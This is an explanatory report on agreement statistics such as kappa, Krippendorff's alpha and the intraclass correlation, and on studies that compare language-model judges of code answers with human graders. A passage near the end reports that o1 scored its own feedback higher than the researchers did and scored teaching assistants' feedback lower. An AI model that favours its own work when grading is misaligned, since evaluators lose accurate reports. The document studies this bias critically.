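Cohen's kappa compares exactly two raters. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews many later extensions, and the best known is Fleiss' kappa, which Joseph Fleiss published in 1971. It works with any fixed number of ratings per answer, and different people can rate different answers. Observed agreement is the proportion of pairs of raters who agree on an answer, averaged over all the answers. To calculate chance agreement, take each score's share of all the ratings, square it, and add up the squares.

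Suppose three raters judge ten answers. They all say yes to six answers, all say no to two, and split two to one in favour of yes on the other two. A two-to-one split contains three pairs of raters, only one of which agrees. Observed agreement is therefore (8 × 1 + 2 × 1/3) ÷ 10, or 0.87. Of the 30 ratings, 22 are yes and 8 are no, so chance agreement is (22/30)² + (8/30)², or 0.61. Fleiss' kappa is (0.87 − 0.61) ÷ (1 − 0.61), or 0.66 when calculated from the unrounded figures.

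Fleiss' kappa pools all the ratings before calculating chance agreement, so one-sided disagreement does not raise it. Both sets with 70% agreement have a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, although their Cohen's kappas were 0.34 and 0.40. But pooling does not correct for skewed scores. The mostly-yes set has a Fleiss' kappa of 0.31, almost the same as its Cohen's kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It allows any number of raters and also allows gaps, such as answers that one rater skipped. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

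alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's simplest example of calculating alpha has two observers who label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six of them, which makes the observed disagreement 0.40. Of the 20 labels, 14 are 0 and 6 are 1. Two labels drawn at random from these, without putting the first back, would differ 44% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.10, so the observers' 60% agreement was hardly better than chance.

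To use alpha on a scale, a researcher has to decide how serious each difference between ratings is. Krippendorff shows the effect of this decision with an example in which four observers assign values from 1 to 5 to twelve items, with seven of the 48 values missing.

| How alpha treats the values | What counts as a large difference | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any two different values differ equally | 0.743 |
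| Ordinal | Values far apart in rank, given how often the observers use those between | 0.815 |
| Interval | Values far apart in number, with the distance squared | 0.849 |
| Ratio | Values far apart relative to their size, so 1 and 2 differ more than 4 and 5 | 0.797 |

For rubric scores, the ordinal version is usually the easiest to defend. An 8 for accuracy is better than a 4, but it doesn't mean the answer is twice as accurate, so the ratio version makes little sense. The interval version assumes that all one-point steps are equal, and they seldom are. On Peng and colleagues' 20-point accuracy scale, the step from 16 to 15 separates trivial inaccuracies from errors that affect understanding, while 18 and 17 have the same description.

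*Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) shows how much these choices can matter, though its evaluation did not involve code. People and several models rated 70 summaries of survey comments on a three-point scale, with each summary divided into three themes. Claude 2.1, now a very old model, agreed with the human ratings 79% of the time, but Cohen's kappa for the same ratings was 0.41, nominal alpha was 0.42 and ordinal alpha was 0.60. The ranking of the judges also depended on the statistic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with people less often than Claude 2.1, at 76%, but had the higher kappa, at 0.44.

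### The intraclass correlation and strict judges

Researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC) for numeric scores. It divides the variation in a set of scores into parts and reports how much comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = variation between answers ÷ (variation between answers + variation from raters and noise)

An ICC of 1 means that all the variation in the grades comes from the answers. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, set out six versions of the ICC and complained that many researchers did not know the versions differed or failed to say which one they had used. The first number in a version's name gives the design. In design 1, different raters grade each item. In designs 2 and 3, the same raters grade every item. Design 2 treats them as representing a wider population of raters, while design 3 is used when only their grades are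 of interest. The second number is 1 if the evaluator will use single ratings, or the number of raters if the evaluator will average their ratings.

Shrout and Fleiss applied all six to one table of scores, in which four judges rated six items. The judges differed greatly in strictness, with average scores of 7.67, 2.50, 4.33 and 6.67.

| Design | One rating | Average of four ratings |
|---|---|---|
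| 1: different raters for each item | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| 2: same raters, standing in for others | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| 3: same raters, no others of interest | 0.71 | 0.91 |

A paper that reported only "ICC = 0.91" for these ratings would suggest excellent agreement, even though one judge's average was less than a third of another's. ICC(3,1), the single-rating version of design 3, is much higher than ICC(2,1) because it excludes differences in how strict the raters are. Shrout and Fleiss describe ICC(3,1) as a measure of consistency and ICC(2,1) as a measure of agreement.

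The difference is clearest when a judge always scores answers two points too low. Suppose a person gives five answers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10, and a model judge gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

| Statistic | Result for the same five answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary (Pearson) correlation | 1.00 |
| ICC(3,1), consistency | 1.00 |
| ICC(2,1), absolute agreement | 0.56 |
| Kappa with quadratic weights | 0.50 |
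| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | 0.40 |
| Percentage agreement | 0% |
| Kappa without weights | −0.14 |

The correlation is 1 because the judge's scores rise exactly in step with the person's. ICC(3,1) is 1 because the raters differ only by a constant. The other statistics are lower because the judge never gives the same score as the person.

The appropriate result depends on how the evaluator will use the scores. If one judge grades every system and the evaluator only wants to know which is better, a constant offset does not change the ranking. Shrout and Fleiss used a similar argument against the statistician John Bartko, who held that consistency was never an acceptable measure of rater reliability. An offset matters when a decision depends on the score itself. With a pass mark of 6, the person would pass three of the five answers and the judge only one. It also matters when evaluators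 combine grades from different judges, or compare a new model's score with one from an older judge.

The ICC also depends on how much the answers vary. If the person's scores were 6, 6, 7, 8 and 8, and the judge still scored each answer exactly two points lower, ICC(2,1) would fall from 0.56 to 0.33. The judge would be just as accurate, but the answers would differ less from one another, so the same offset would make up more of the total variation. Evaluators will therefore get a higher ICC if they check a judge on a mixture of excellent and terrible answers than if they check it on answers from several good models, although the second check is closer to what most benchmarks need.

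### Wider tolerances and fewer classes

Researchers can also raise agreement by counting scores that are merely close as matches. In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) had one person grade 200 responses to coding tasks on a ten-point scale and compared the grades with those of three language-model judges, all now old. They calculated linearly weighted kappa three times, counting scores as matches if they were within one point of each other, then two, then three.

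| Judge | Within 1 point | Within 2 points | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo also had 85% agreement with the person when scores up to three points apart counted as a match. That tolerance is very wide on this scale. If the person gives a response 5, any score from 2 to 8 matches. Two raters who picked scores from 1 to 10 at random would be within one point of each other 28% of the time, and within three points 58% of the time.

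The wider tolerance also makes the judges harder to tell apart. The gap between the best and worst kappa shrinks from 0.13 to about 0.02, and Claude 3 Haiku overtakes GPT-4 Turbo. Sivapiran and Uddin chose GPT-3.5 Turbo for their study because it came first at every tolerance. That is a fair reason to prefer it over the other two, but it doesn't show that it was good enough. Many of the improvements they measured with it were smaller than one point, and a kappa that counts scores three points apart as agreement is little evidence that a judge can detect such small changes.

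Merging scores into two classes has a similar effect. In *Never Come Up Empty*, Lei, Noei and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o give each answer to a programming question a single score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, correctness and detail. They checked GPT-4o against two human annotators on 54 pairs of answers, after converting its scores of 2 to 5 to 0 and its scores of 6 to 9 to 1. No answer in the sample scored 1 or 10 on the original scale. They describe the resulting kappa as "moderate" but do not give the number.

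After the conversion, a 6 counts as the same grade as a 9 and the opposite grade to a 5. This can raise or lower kappa, depending on how many answers fall near the boundary. The check also did not test the distinctions the researchers later relied on. In one comparison, adding retrieved Stack Overflow posts raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B's answers from 5.31 to 5.95. Averaging over 385 questions can reveal a difference that small even if single scores are noisy, as long as the judge does not favour one kind of answer for another reason, such as length. Agreement on two broad classes cannot rule out that kind of bias.

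### How uncertain a small check is

A kappa from a few dozen judgments is only an estimate, and another sample of answers would give a different one. Fleiss and colleagues corrected earlier formulas for its standard error, which measures how much kappa would typically vary from sample to sample. When both raters say yes half the time, their formula reduces to

standard error = √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) ÷ number of judgments) ÷ 0.5

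A kappa of 0.76 then corresponds to 88% agreement. With 30 judgments, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 30) ÷ 0.5, or 0.119. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 0.76 ± 0.23. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a mediocre 0.53 to a nearly perfect 0.99. Agreement on one more answer, 27 of the 30 instead of 26, raises kappa from about 0.73 to about 0.80. To narrow the interval to ± 0.10, the evaluator would need about 160 judgments.

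Skewed scores make the estimate of kappa less certain as well as lower. By the full formula, kappa is 0.70 ± 0.14 for the evenly split set of 100 judgments and 0.32 ± 0.26 for the mostly-yes set. Researchers sometimes justify a sample by its margin of error. Ben Sghaier and colleagues, for example, give about ± 9.8 percentage points for their 100 comments. That margin applies to a simple percentage, and the margin for kappa can be much wider.

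The formula assumes a large sample. With very few judgments, or a kappa close to 1, the interval can extend past 1, even though kappa cannot exceed 1. In *cohen.kappa*, the manual page for a widely used statistics program, Revelle recommends cutting the interval off at 1 in such cases and notes that the real uncertainty is not symmetrical. Bootstrapping can show this asymmetry. It draws many new samples from the existing judgments and recalculates kappa for each.

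The formula also assumes that the judgments are independent, which grades from question-specific rubrics usually are not. If raters apply ten yes/no items to each of 30 answers, they make 300 judgments, but a rater who misunderstands one answer may get several of its items wrong. The true uncertainty could then be closer to that of 30 judgments than of 300. A bootstrap can allow for this by resampling whole answers, with all their items, instead of single judgments.

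### What "substantial agreement" means

Papers often translate kappa into words. The usual labels come from a 1977 article by Richard Landis and Gary Koch.

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

The boundaries are conventions that Landis and Koch themselves called arbitrary. In *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, Bland describes 94 English schoolchildren who were asked twice, once on paper and once in an interview, whether they had ever smoked a cigarette. Of these, 86 gave the same answer both times, for a kappa of 0.80, which is "substantial". If one more child had answered no both times instead of changing a no to a yes, kappa would have been 0.83, or "almost perfect". Bland points out that how much agreement is enough depends on the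 use. A team can tolerate more mistakes from a judge that helps it choose which answers to read first than from one that decides, with no human check, which answers developers see.

The labels also depend on choices they don't show. Agreement for Sivapiran and Uddin's main judge rises from "fair" to "substantial" when the tolerance widens from one point to three. Bedemariam and colleagues use a stricter convention for Krippendorff's alpha, in which 0.80 marks strong agreement and anything below 0.67 is low. By that standard, Claude 2.1's ordinal alpha of 0.60 is low, while its kappa of 0.41 for the same ratings is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale.

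### Agreement on rankings

Some evaluators check whether a judge ranks systems in the same order as people do. This is a much easier test than grading single answers correctly, because averaging over many answers largely cancels random errors. Shrout and Fleiss's example shows a milder form of this effect: averaging four raters' scores raised the consistency ICC from 0.71 to 0.91.

A hypothetical judge's scores on a ten-point scale are right on average but typically off by three points in either direction (a standard deviation of 3). Only about a quarter of its scores are within one point of the right one. But if it grades 400 answers from each of two systems, the error in each system's average is typically just 0.15 points, so the judge will almost always rank the better system first when the true difference is a full point. An evaluator could sensibly use this judge to compare the two systems,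 but a developer who used it to decide whether to trust a particular explanation would often go wrong.

A judge may also grade most answers nearly as people do and still rank two similar systems in the wrong order, because it gives slightly higher grades to one system's writing style. Averaging does not remove this error, since it always favors the same system. Matching ranks are also weak evidence when there are few systems, since two raters who ordered three systems at random would produce the same order one time in six.

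## Studies in which people do the grading

Evaluators usually check a model judge by comparing its grades with people's, so the check is only as reliable as the people's grades. Agreement between people ranges from barely better than chance to nearly perfect, depending on what they grade and how they prepare. Much of the evidence comes from people who graded programs, bug fixes or feedback on students' work. Their rates of agreement do not apply directly to answers about code, but their reasons for disagreeing often do.

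### Graders with a rubric but no training

For *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024), Messer, Brown and colleagues paid 28 students at King's College London to grade introductory Java assignments, in which first-year students had extended a simulation of predators and prey. The graders ranged from third-year undergraduates to doctoral students, and most had never graded before. They worked in seven groups of four, and each group graded its own set of 40 assignments. They gave each program separate grades, from F to A++, for correctness, code elegance, readability and documentation. They had the course's rubric, which describes the work that deserves each grade, but no training in applying it.

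The graders received the assignments in two batches of 20, two weeks apart. They were not told that the second batch repeated one assignment from the first. The table gives two measures of agreement between graders, averaged over the seven groups, and the average distance between a grader's two grades for the repeated assignment. AC2 is a version of Gwet's AC1 that gives credit for near misses.

| Criterion | Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | Gwet's AC2 | Change on regrading, in grade steps |
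|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.22 | 0.63 | 1.79 |
| Code elegance | 0.10 | 0.59 | 1.25 |
| Readability | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| Documentation | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.57 |

Readability has the highest AC2 and the lowest alpha. The graders gave mostly high marks, with only about 10% of assignments below B-, so much of their agreement counts as chance under alpha but not under AC2. The two figures suggest that the graders used the same part of the scale but hardly agreed on which programs were better. For correctness, the best group's alpha was only 0.45, and the worst group's was slightly below 0.

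One program completed all the basic tasks but opened three windows, one of which did nothing. Its four grades for correctness were D, C-, B+ and A+. The two stricter graders objected to the windows, while the other two gave more weight to the tasks the students had completed. The rubric allowed both views, since a C was for work that violated "minor details" and a D for work in which "some tasks" were incomplete. Graders agreed most about the worst programs, such as those that did not compile or contained nothing the students had written. They typically differed by three steps or more in the middle of the scale.

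Some of the disagreement was accidental. One program received an A+, an A and two Fs because the researchers, while removing the students' names, had copied in extra files that stopped it from compiling. They told the graders to delete the files, but some apparently did not.

Peng and colleagues' scale for grading answers about code is described in similarly vague words, such as "some" errors and "several" important points, so untrained raters would probably disagree about the middle scores there too.

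Of the 28 graders, 22 did not notice the repeated assignment, and only one of those 22 gave it the same four grades again. Even so, 24 of the 28 said afterwards that they had graded consistently. The averages in the table seem to include the six who did notice. One of the six suspected plagiarism and changed both sets of grades to F, so the average change among the 22 who did not notice may be slightly larger than the table shows. Each grader graded only one assignment twice, which is not enough to tell careful graders from careless ones.

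Graders agreed with one another most about correctness, but they also changed their own minds about it most. Messer and colleagues suggest that the graders, as experienced programmers, had settled tastes in style but were still learning what a good solution to this assignment looked like. The same could easily happen with answers about an unfamiliar project, because a rater who learns how the code works while grading will catch errors in later answers that they missed in earlier ones.

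### What a shared rubric changes

In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google (2025) measured how much of the disagreement between raters comes from the rubric. Three of the researchers each wrote their own rubric for five bugs, then judged whether 52 patches (program changes intended to fix a bug) were valid. All the patches passed the test that had exposed the bug, so the raters had to decide whether each one was a proper repair. Agreement between the raters was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.31.

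Each researcher then judged the same patches again with a colleague's rubric. Cohen's kappa between a researcher's two sets of verdicts was 0.35 to 0.49, so changing the rubric altered the verdicts almost as much as changing the researcher did. When two researchers both used a rubric that one of them had written, kappa between their verdicts rose to 0.53 to 0.84.

The researchers then discussed their disagreements and wrote shared rubrics, each giving the cause of the bug, a checklist of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. Three new raters, who had not taken part in the discussions and so could learn the researchers' conclusions only from the rubrics, graded the same 52 patches and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66. The rise from 0.31 may not be due to the rubrics alone, because the raters changed too. There were also only five bugs, so one or two especially clear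 rubrics could account for much of the improvement.

In a larger check, three raters used a shared rubric to assess 115 patches for 48 bugs. All three agreed on 81 patches, and their alpha was 0.60. Shi and colleagues sorted the other 34 by the cause of the disagreement.

| Cause of the disagreement | Patches |
|---|---|
| A rater overlooked a requirement in the rubric | 15 |
| Raters differed over changes that the fix did not need | 9 |
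| The rubric was unclear, incomplete or contradictory | 8 |
| Raters differed over whether the code was correct | 2 |

Only two disagreements were about whether the code was right. The most common cause was an oversight, which a second reading could fix. People grading answers against a long, question-specific rubric could also overlook things, such as a required fact in the middle of a paragraph. Answers can also include true statements that the developer did not ask for, which are similar to unneeded changes in code. The people writing a rubric for answers could decide in advance whether to deduct marks for these statements.

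Raters who write a detailed rubric themselves can agree more closely still. The three authors who graded the answers in *RubberDuckBench* reached 0.991.

### What discussion changes

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) graded ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions from Stack Overflow and recorded how agreement between two raters changed as they discussed their differences. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, so the results on quality are out of date, but the paper remains one of the more detailed accounts of people grading answers to programming questions.

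The raters judged answers on correctness, comprehensiveness, conciseness and consistency with the human answer that the questioner had accepted. Comprehensiveness here means completeness: an answer had to address every part of the question and give a full solution. The raters labelled most faults sentence by sentence, with separate labels for faults such as factual errors and redundant remarks.

The two raters labelled their first 20 answers independently, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45. They discussed the conflicts, merged overlapping labels and rewrote vague definitions. They then relabelled ten of the same answers and reached 0.79, which is weak evidence of improvement because they had just discussed those answers. After another revision they labelled 20 new answers and reached 0.83, which is much better evidence that they had learned to apply the labels in the same way.

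Kabir and colleagues do not give separate kappas for the four criteria, so agreement on one of them could be weak despite the 0.83. The two raters divided up the remaining answers, so most of the 517 had only one rater. The whole process took about 216 person-hours.

They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers, and judged 35% incomplete, 77% too wordy and 78% inconsistent with the accepted human answer. At least 26% of all the answers therefore differed from the human answer without containing an error, even if every incorrect answer was also inconsistent. Some of these differences were harmless, such as offering four solutions where the human had offered one. A rater who followed Peng and colleagues' instruction to lower the score for any deviation from the reference answer would have marked down many of these correct answers.

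### Separating strict raters from hard criteria

A low score can mean that an answer was poor, that the criterion was hard to meet or that the rater was strict. Shin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, tried to separate these causes with a Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing.

One study used 249 exchanges between students on a C++ course and CodeHelp, a language-model tutor that explains errors but avoids handing over solutions. The students had submitted code, an error message or a description of their problem, so the tutor's replies are answers about code, though they are meant to teach. Two experts graded every reply on five criteria. Before grading, they studied the rubric and worked examples, graded 20 replies separately and met to resolve their differences. They checked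 in with each other again halfway through.

The core of the model is one line:

log-odds of a yes = quality of the reply − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater

Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance that the rater says yes, log-odds of −1 mean 27%, and log-odds of −2 mean 12%. The model estimates all three quantities together from the pattern of yeses. Its estimate of an expert's severity rises if that expert says yes less often than the other to the same replies, and its estimate of a criterion's difficulty rises if both experts say yes less often on that criterion than on the others. The method is most useful when raters grade different replies, because a rater who happened to get worse replies would otherwise look strict. Shin and colleagues also added a term for whether the student had supplied enough information for a useful reply.

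| Criterion | Yes from expert 1 | Yes from expert 2 | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the student's mistakes | 53% | 51% | 1.52 |
| Locates the mistakes in the code | 54% | 48% | 1.55 |
| Gives relevant guidance | 41% | 39% | 0.00 |
| Guidance is accurate | 89% | 88% | −1.58 |
| Next steps are correct | 83% | 87% | −1.49 |

Neither expert was noticeably stricter overall. Their estimated severities were −0.036 and +0.036, so if an average rater had a 50% chance of saying yes, one expert would have a 51% chance and the other 49%.

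Two raters with the same severity can still disagree about every reply, if each approves half of the replies but they choose opposite halves. Shin and colleagues describe Cohen's kappa for the two experts as low to moderate, without giving the figures, and attribute this to skewed scores. Skew could be the reason for the last two criteria, where the experts said yes more than 80% of the time, but it is a poor explanation for the first two, where yeses and noes were almost evenly split. A single severity for each rater also hides differences between criteria. The second expert was stricter than the first about locating mistakes and more lenient about next steps.

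The difficulty estimates are also odd. Relevant guidance received the fewest yeses, yet identifying and locating mistakes have much higher difficulty estimates. Both experts graded every reply on every criterion, so the criterion with the fewest yeses should normally come out as the hardest in a Rasch model. The adjustment for missing information is too small to reverse the order. Shin and colleagues conclude that diagnosis is the tutor's main weakness, but the raw percentages are at least as strong evidence that the main weakness is guidance.

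The gap between those three criteria and accuracy is large enough to remain despite this problem. The tutor's guidance was usually true, but about half of its replies did not fully diagnose what was wrong with the student's code. The scoring was strict, since the researchers counted partial credit as a no, so a reply that found two of three mistakes failed. Even so, a grader who scored only whether the statements were true would have rated this tutor far too highly.

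### The criteria people agree on least

Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, report how closely carefully trained graders agreed on each criterion. They graded feedback on an exercise in which students read a short piece of Python and describe its purpose in plain English. Nine teaching assistants wrote 270 of the feedback messages, and OpenAI's o1, now an old model, wrote another 90. Good feedback was supposed to help the student try again without revealing the answer.

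Three of the researchers gave each message 0, 1 or 2 points on five criteria, without knowing who had written it. They had abandoned a four-level scale because they could not reliably tell the levels apart. In each of three training rounds, they scored 20 messages separately, discussed their differences and refined the rubric. They then graded the rest independently. o1 also graded all 360 messages, with the same rubric but without the training. The table shows one average for the three pairs of people and another for the three pairings of a person with o1.

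| Criterion | Same score, two people | Weighted kappa, two people | Same score, person and o1 | Weighted kappa, person and o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges what is right | 75% | 0.55 | 58% | 0.34 |
| Identifies what is wrong | 69% | 0.45 | 57% | 0.22 |
| Guides the student | 81% | 0.56 | 64% | 0.34 |
| Conceals the answer | 78% | 0.71 | 75% | 0.57 |
| Sounds conversational | 93% | 0.32 | 93% | 0.28 |

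Conversational tone has the lowest kappa between people, although they gave the same score 93% of the time. Nearly every message earned full marks for tone, so a few disagreements were enough to lower kappa. The researchers suggest dropping the criterion, since current models rarely fail it. Raters gave matching scores least often when judging how well a message identified what was wrong, and kappa there was only 0.45. A message earns 2 points for stating an error explicitly and 1 for implying it, and people can easily disagree about what a sentence implies. Raters were more consistent in judging how well a message concealed the correct answer, probably because they could compare the message with that answer.

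In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), people grading answers about code also agreed least on style. Their alpha was 0.82 to 0.84 for correctness, completeness and reasoning but only 0.32 for clarity. Clarity may be a matter of taste, or the answers may all have been so clear that their scores varied little. Agreement on reasoning may be high partly because people lowered both the reasoning and correctness scores for the same factual error.

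o1 agreed with people less than they agreed with one another on all five criteria, by weighted kappa. It also gave its own feedback higher scores than the researchers did, and gave the teaching assistants' feedback lower ones. Chen, Haldar and colleagues call this self-preference. With only one model both writing and judging, they could not tell whether o1 favoured its own writing in particular or polished, model-like writing in general. Its lack of training could account for some of the lower agreement, but it is harder to see why that alone would raise the scores of one group of messages and lower those of the other.

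### Errors that readers miss

Raters can also agree because they have all missed the same error. In a second experiment, Kabir and colleagues asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to assess pairs of answers to Stack Overflow questions, with one answer in each pair by ChatGPT and the other by a person. The researchers prepared eight questions and knew that ChatGPT had answered five of them incorrectly. The participants could run code, read documentation and search the web, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT.

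The 12 participants failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. Seven said that ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations had persuaded them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missed errors, though with 12 people they could have detected only a strong one. On average, the participants still rated the human answers higher for correctness, at 4.41 out of 5 against 3.21 for ChatGPT's.

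Each participant had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, or roughly four minutes to read and check each pair of answers. Evaluators who hire raters to grade hundreds of answers may not give them much longer, and an answer about a large project takes more work to verify than most Stack Overflow answers. Two hurried raters who both trust a fluent explanation will agree that it is accurate. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 did, but they also write well, and a reader who seldom finds an error may stop looking.

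### Agreement through AI feedback

If people disagree because they read the guidelines differently, an AI system could help them apply the guidelines consistently. Researchers tested this idea in a 2026 experiment on model-written code in Python, Java, JavaScript, Go and Swift. They collected more than 2,400 ratings of readability, modularity, style, understandability and effort. The raters worked without help in one condition and with AI feedback tuned to the rubric in the other. Cronbach's alpha was up to 0.19 higher with the feedback, and the gains were largest for Python and Swift.

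Cronbach's alpha, when calculated across raters, measures how closely their scores rise and fall together. It equals the consistency version of the intraclass correlation for averaged ratings, so it is not affected by some raters being stricter than others.

The researchers credit the improvement to clearer guidelines and argue that the raters kept their legitimate differences of opinion. That is plausible, since ambiguous guidelines do cause disagreement, as happened with the patches at Google. But raters who all receive feedback from the same source may also move towards the opinion in that feedback. Suppose three raters would give a program 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and the feedback implies an 8. If each rater moves halfway towards 8, the scores become 6, 7 and 8. The range halves, but the average rises from 6 to 7. If the program deserved a 5, the raters would agree more closely but their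 average score would be less accurate.

Ratings of readability and understandability were also strongly correlated (rank correlation 0.85). The researchers take this as a sign that the raters judged coherently, since readable code should be easier to understand. It could equally mean that the raters based both scores on one overall impression, perhaps formed from the feedback.

Human discussion carries a similar risk, because two raters can talk each other into the same mistake. An evaluator could test for shared influence by giving some raters deliberately wrong feedback and seeing whether their scores shift toward it. To test whether feedback improves judgment, the evaluator could plant known errors in the material and count how many the raters catch with and without feedback. For answers about code, runnable examples like those Mohammad and colleagues wrote could establish which statements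 are false before grading starts.

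## Studies that compare model judges with human raters

Two teams that published benchmarks in 2026 reached opposite conclusions about model judges. Mohammed and colleagues tested a model judge on *RubberDuckBench*, found it less reliable than human raters, and graded every answer by hand. Raghavendra and colleagues compared three model judges with human raters, found close agreement, and used Claude Opus 4.5 to apply the rubrics throughout *SWE Atlas*.

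Mohammed and colleagues collected 900 answers from 20 models, which each attempted 15 questions three times. The three authors who graded them reached an ICC of 0.991. With model judging the ICC was 0.709, and some scores were wrong by more than 20%, which is about a point and a half on the seven-point rubric for the map question. Both ICCs are the consistency version, which is unaffected by one grader being uniformly stricter than another, so the judge's scores must have differed from the authors' on which answers were better, or by how much. Mohammed and colleagues do not report which model was the judge, what instructions it was given or how many answers it graded, so readers cannot tell whether a stronger model would have done better.

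Raghavendra and colleagues collected 200 yes/no judgments from people and from each of three models. Agreement with the people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5. In a separate test, Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the items. This rules out random variation as a serious problem, but not mistakes that the model repeats each time.

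Only some of the 200 judgments are of answers about code; the rest are of work on writing tests and restructuring programs. The rubrics average between 10.5 and 17.4 items, so if the graders marked every item for each submission, they looked at fewer than 20 submissions. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote the submissions, so two of the three judges were partly grading their own work.

### The other comparisons

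Five more studies compared judges with people on general scales, and all of them gave the judge a reference answer. The largest is *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026), which tested two ways for a model to find the code it needs. The model either looks up passages in an index prepared in advance (semantic search) or sends a second model to explore the files and report back (deep agentic search). Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers with the five criteria from *SWE-QA*, and the researchers converted the totals into a pass (70 or more out of 100), a partial pass (50 to 70) or a fail. Three outside engineers gave their own verdicts on 800 of the answers without knowing which system had written them.

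*Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026) used questions that students asked about their own Python programs. An expert wrote a reference answer to each question. A model judge then scored other answers from 0 to 5 on how well they covered the expert's teaching points.

| Study | Model judge | People | Sample and unit | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and judge |
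|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammed and colleagues | Not named | 3 authors | Points per answer; judge's sample not given | ICC 0.991 | ICC 0.709 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 | Number not given | 200 yes/no items | Not reported | Kappa 0.78, 0.84, 0.88 |
| Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 engineers | 800 answers, three verdicts | Fleiss' kappa 0.81 | Kappa 0.74 |
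| *DeepRepoQA* | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 experts | 360 answers, scores | Rank correlation 0.76 | Rank correlation 0.83 |
| Alebachew and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o | 2 engineers | 30 answers, scores from 1 to 10 | Weighted kappa 0.78 | Weighted kappa 0.77 and 0.87 |
| Van Mullem and colleagues | Not named in the main text | 1 expert | 100 answers, scores from 0 to 5 | None possible | Weighted kappa 0.655 |
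| Peng and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 engineers | Average scores of 5 systems | Not reported | Same ranking; no figure per answer |

All the studies date from 2026 except the one by Peng and colleagues, which first appeared in 2025. They also differ on whether a judge agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. The judge did in *DeepRepoQA*, and it did about as well or better in the check by Alebachew and colleagues, but it fell far short in *RubberDuckBench*. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues found a smaller shortfall, but they compared the judge with the engineers' majority verdict, which is steadier than one engineer's opinion, so agreement with a single engineer would probably have been a little lower than 0.74.

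### How the unit changes the result

Part of the spread comes from what researchers compared. The reliability study in *DeepRepoQA* shows this because it reports several units of comparison for the same grades. The researchers drew one what, one why, one where and one how question from each of 15 projects and collected answers from six systems, all using GPT-5.1. Three experts and three model judges scored the 360 answers.

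| What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| One expert's and one judge's scores for each answer, averaged over all nine pairings | Rank correlation 0.83 |
| The experts' average and the judges' average for each answer | Pearson correlation 0.97 |
| Which of two systems did better, with ties allowed | 88% agreement, kappa 0.73 |
| The order of the systems | Rank correlation 0.90 |

These judges look fairly good or nearly perfect, depending on the row of the table. The 0.97 comes from comparing a panel of three judges with a panel of three experts. An evaluator who plans to use one judge should expect a figure closer to 0.83.

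The 0.90 for the order of the systems is less impressive than it looks, because with so few systems a single swap between neighbours produces it. (It also seems to leave one system out. Six systems without ties cannot give a rank correlation of exactly 0.90, but five can, and the reported p-value of 0.037 fits five.)

A judge that agrees well with people on single rubric items may agree less well with them on whole answers. In *SWE Atlas*, a kappa of 0.88 on rubric items means about 94% agreement if yes and no are equally common. Because one failed item fails the whole answer, independent errors at that rate would reject nearly half of the answers that deserve to pass a ten-item rubric. Real disagreements probably cluster on a few debatable items, so the true share should be lower. But the benchmark's main result is the share of answers that pass, and Raghavendra and colleagues do not report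 how often people and the judge agree on whether an answer passes.

### Judges that are stricter with some systems

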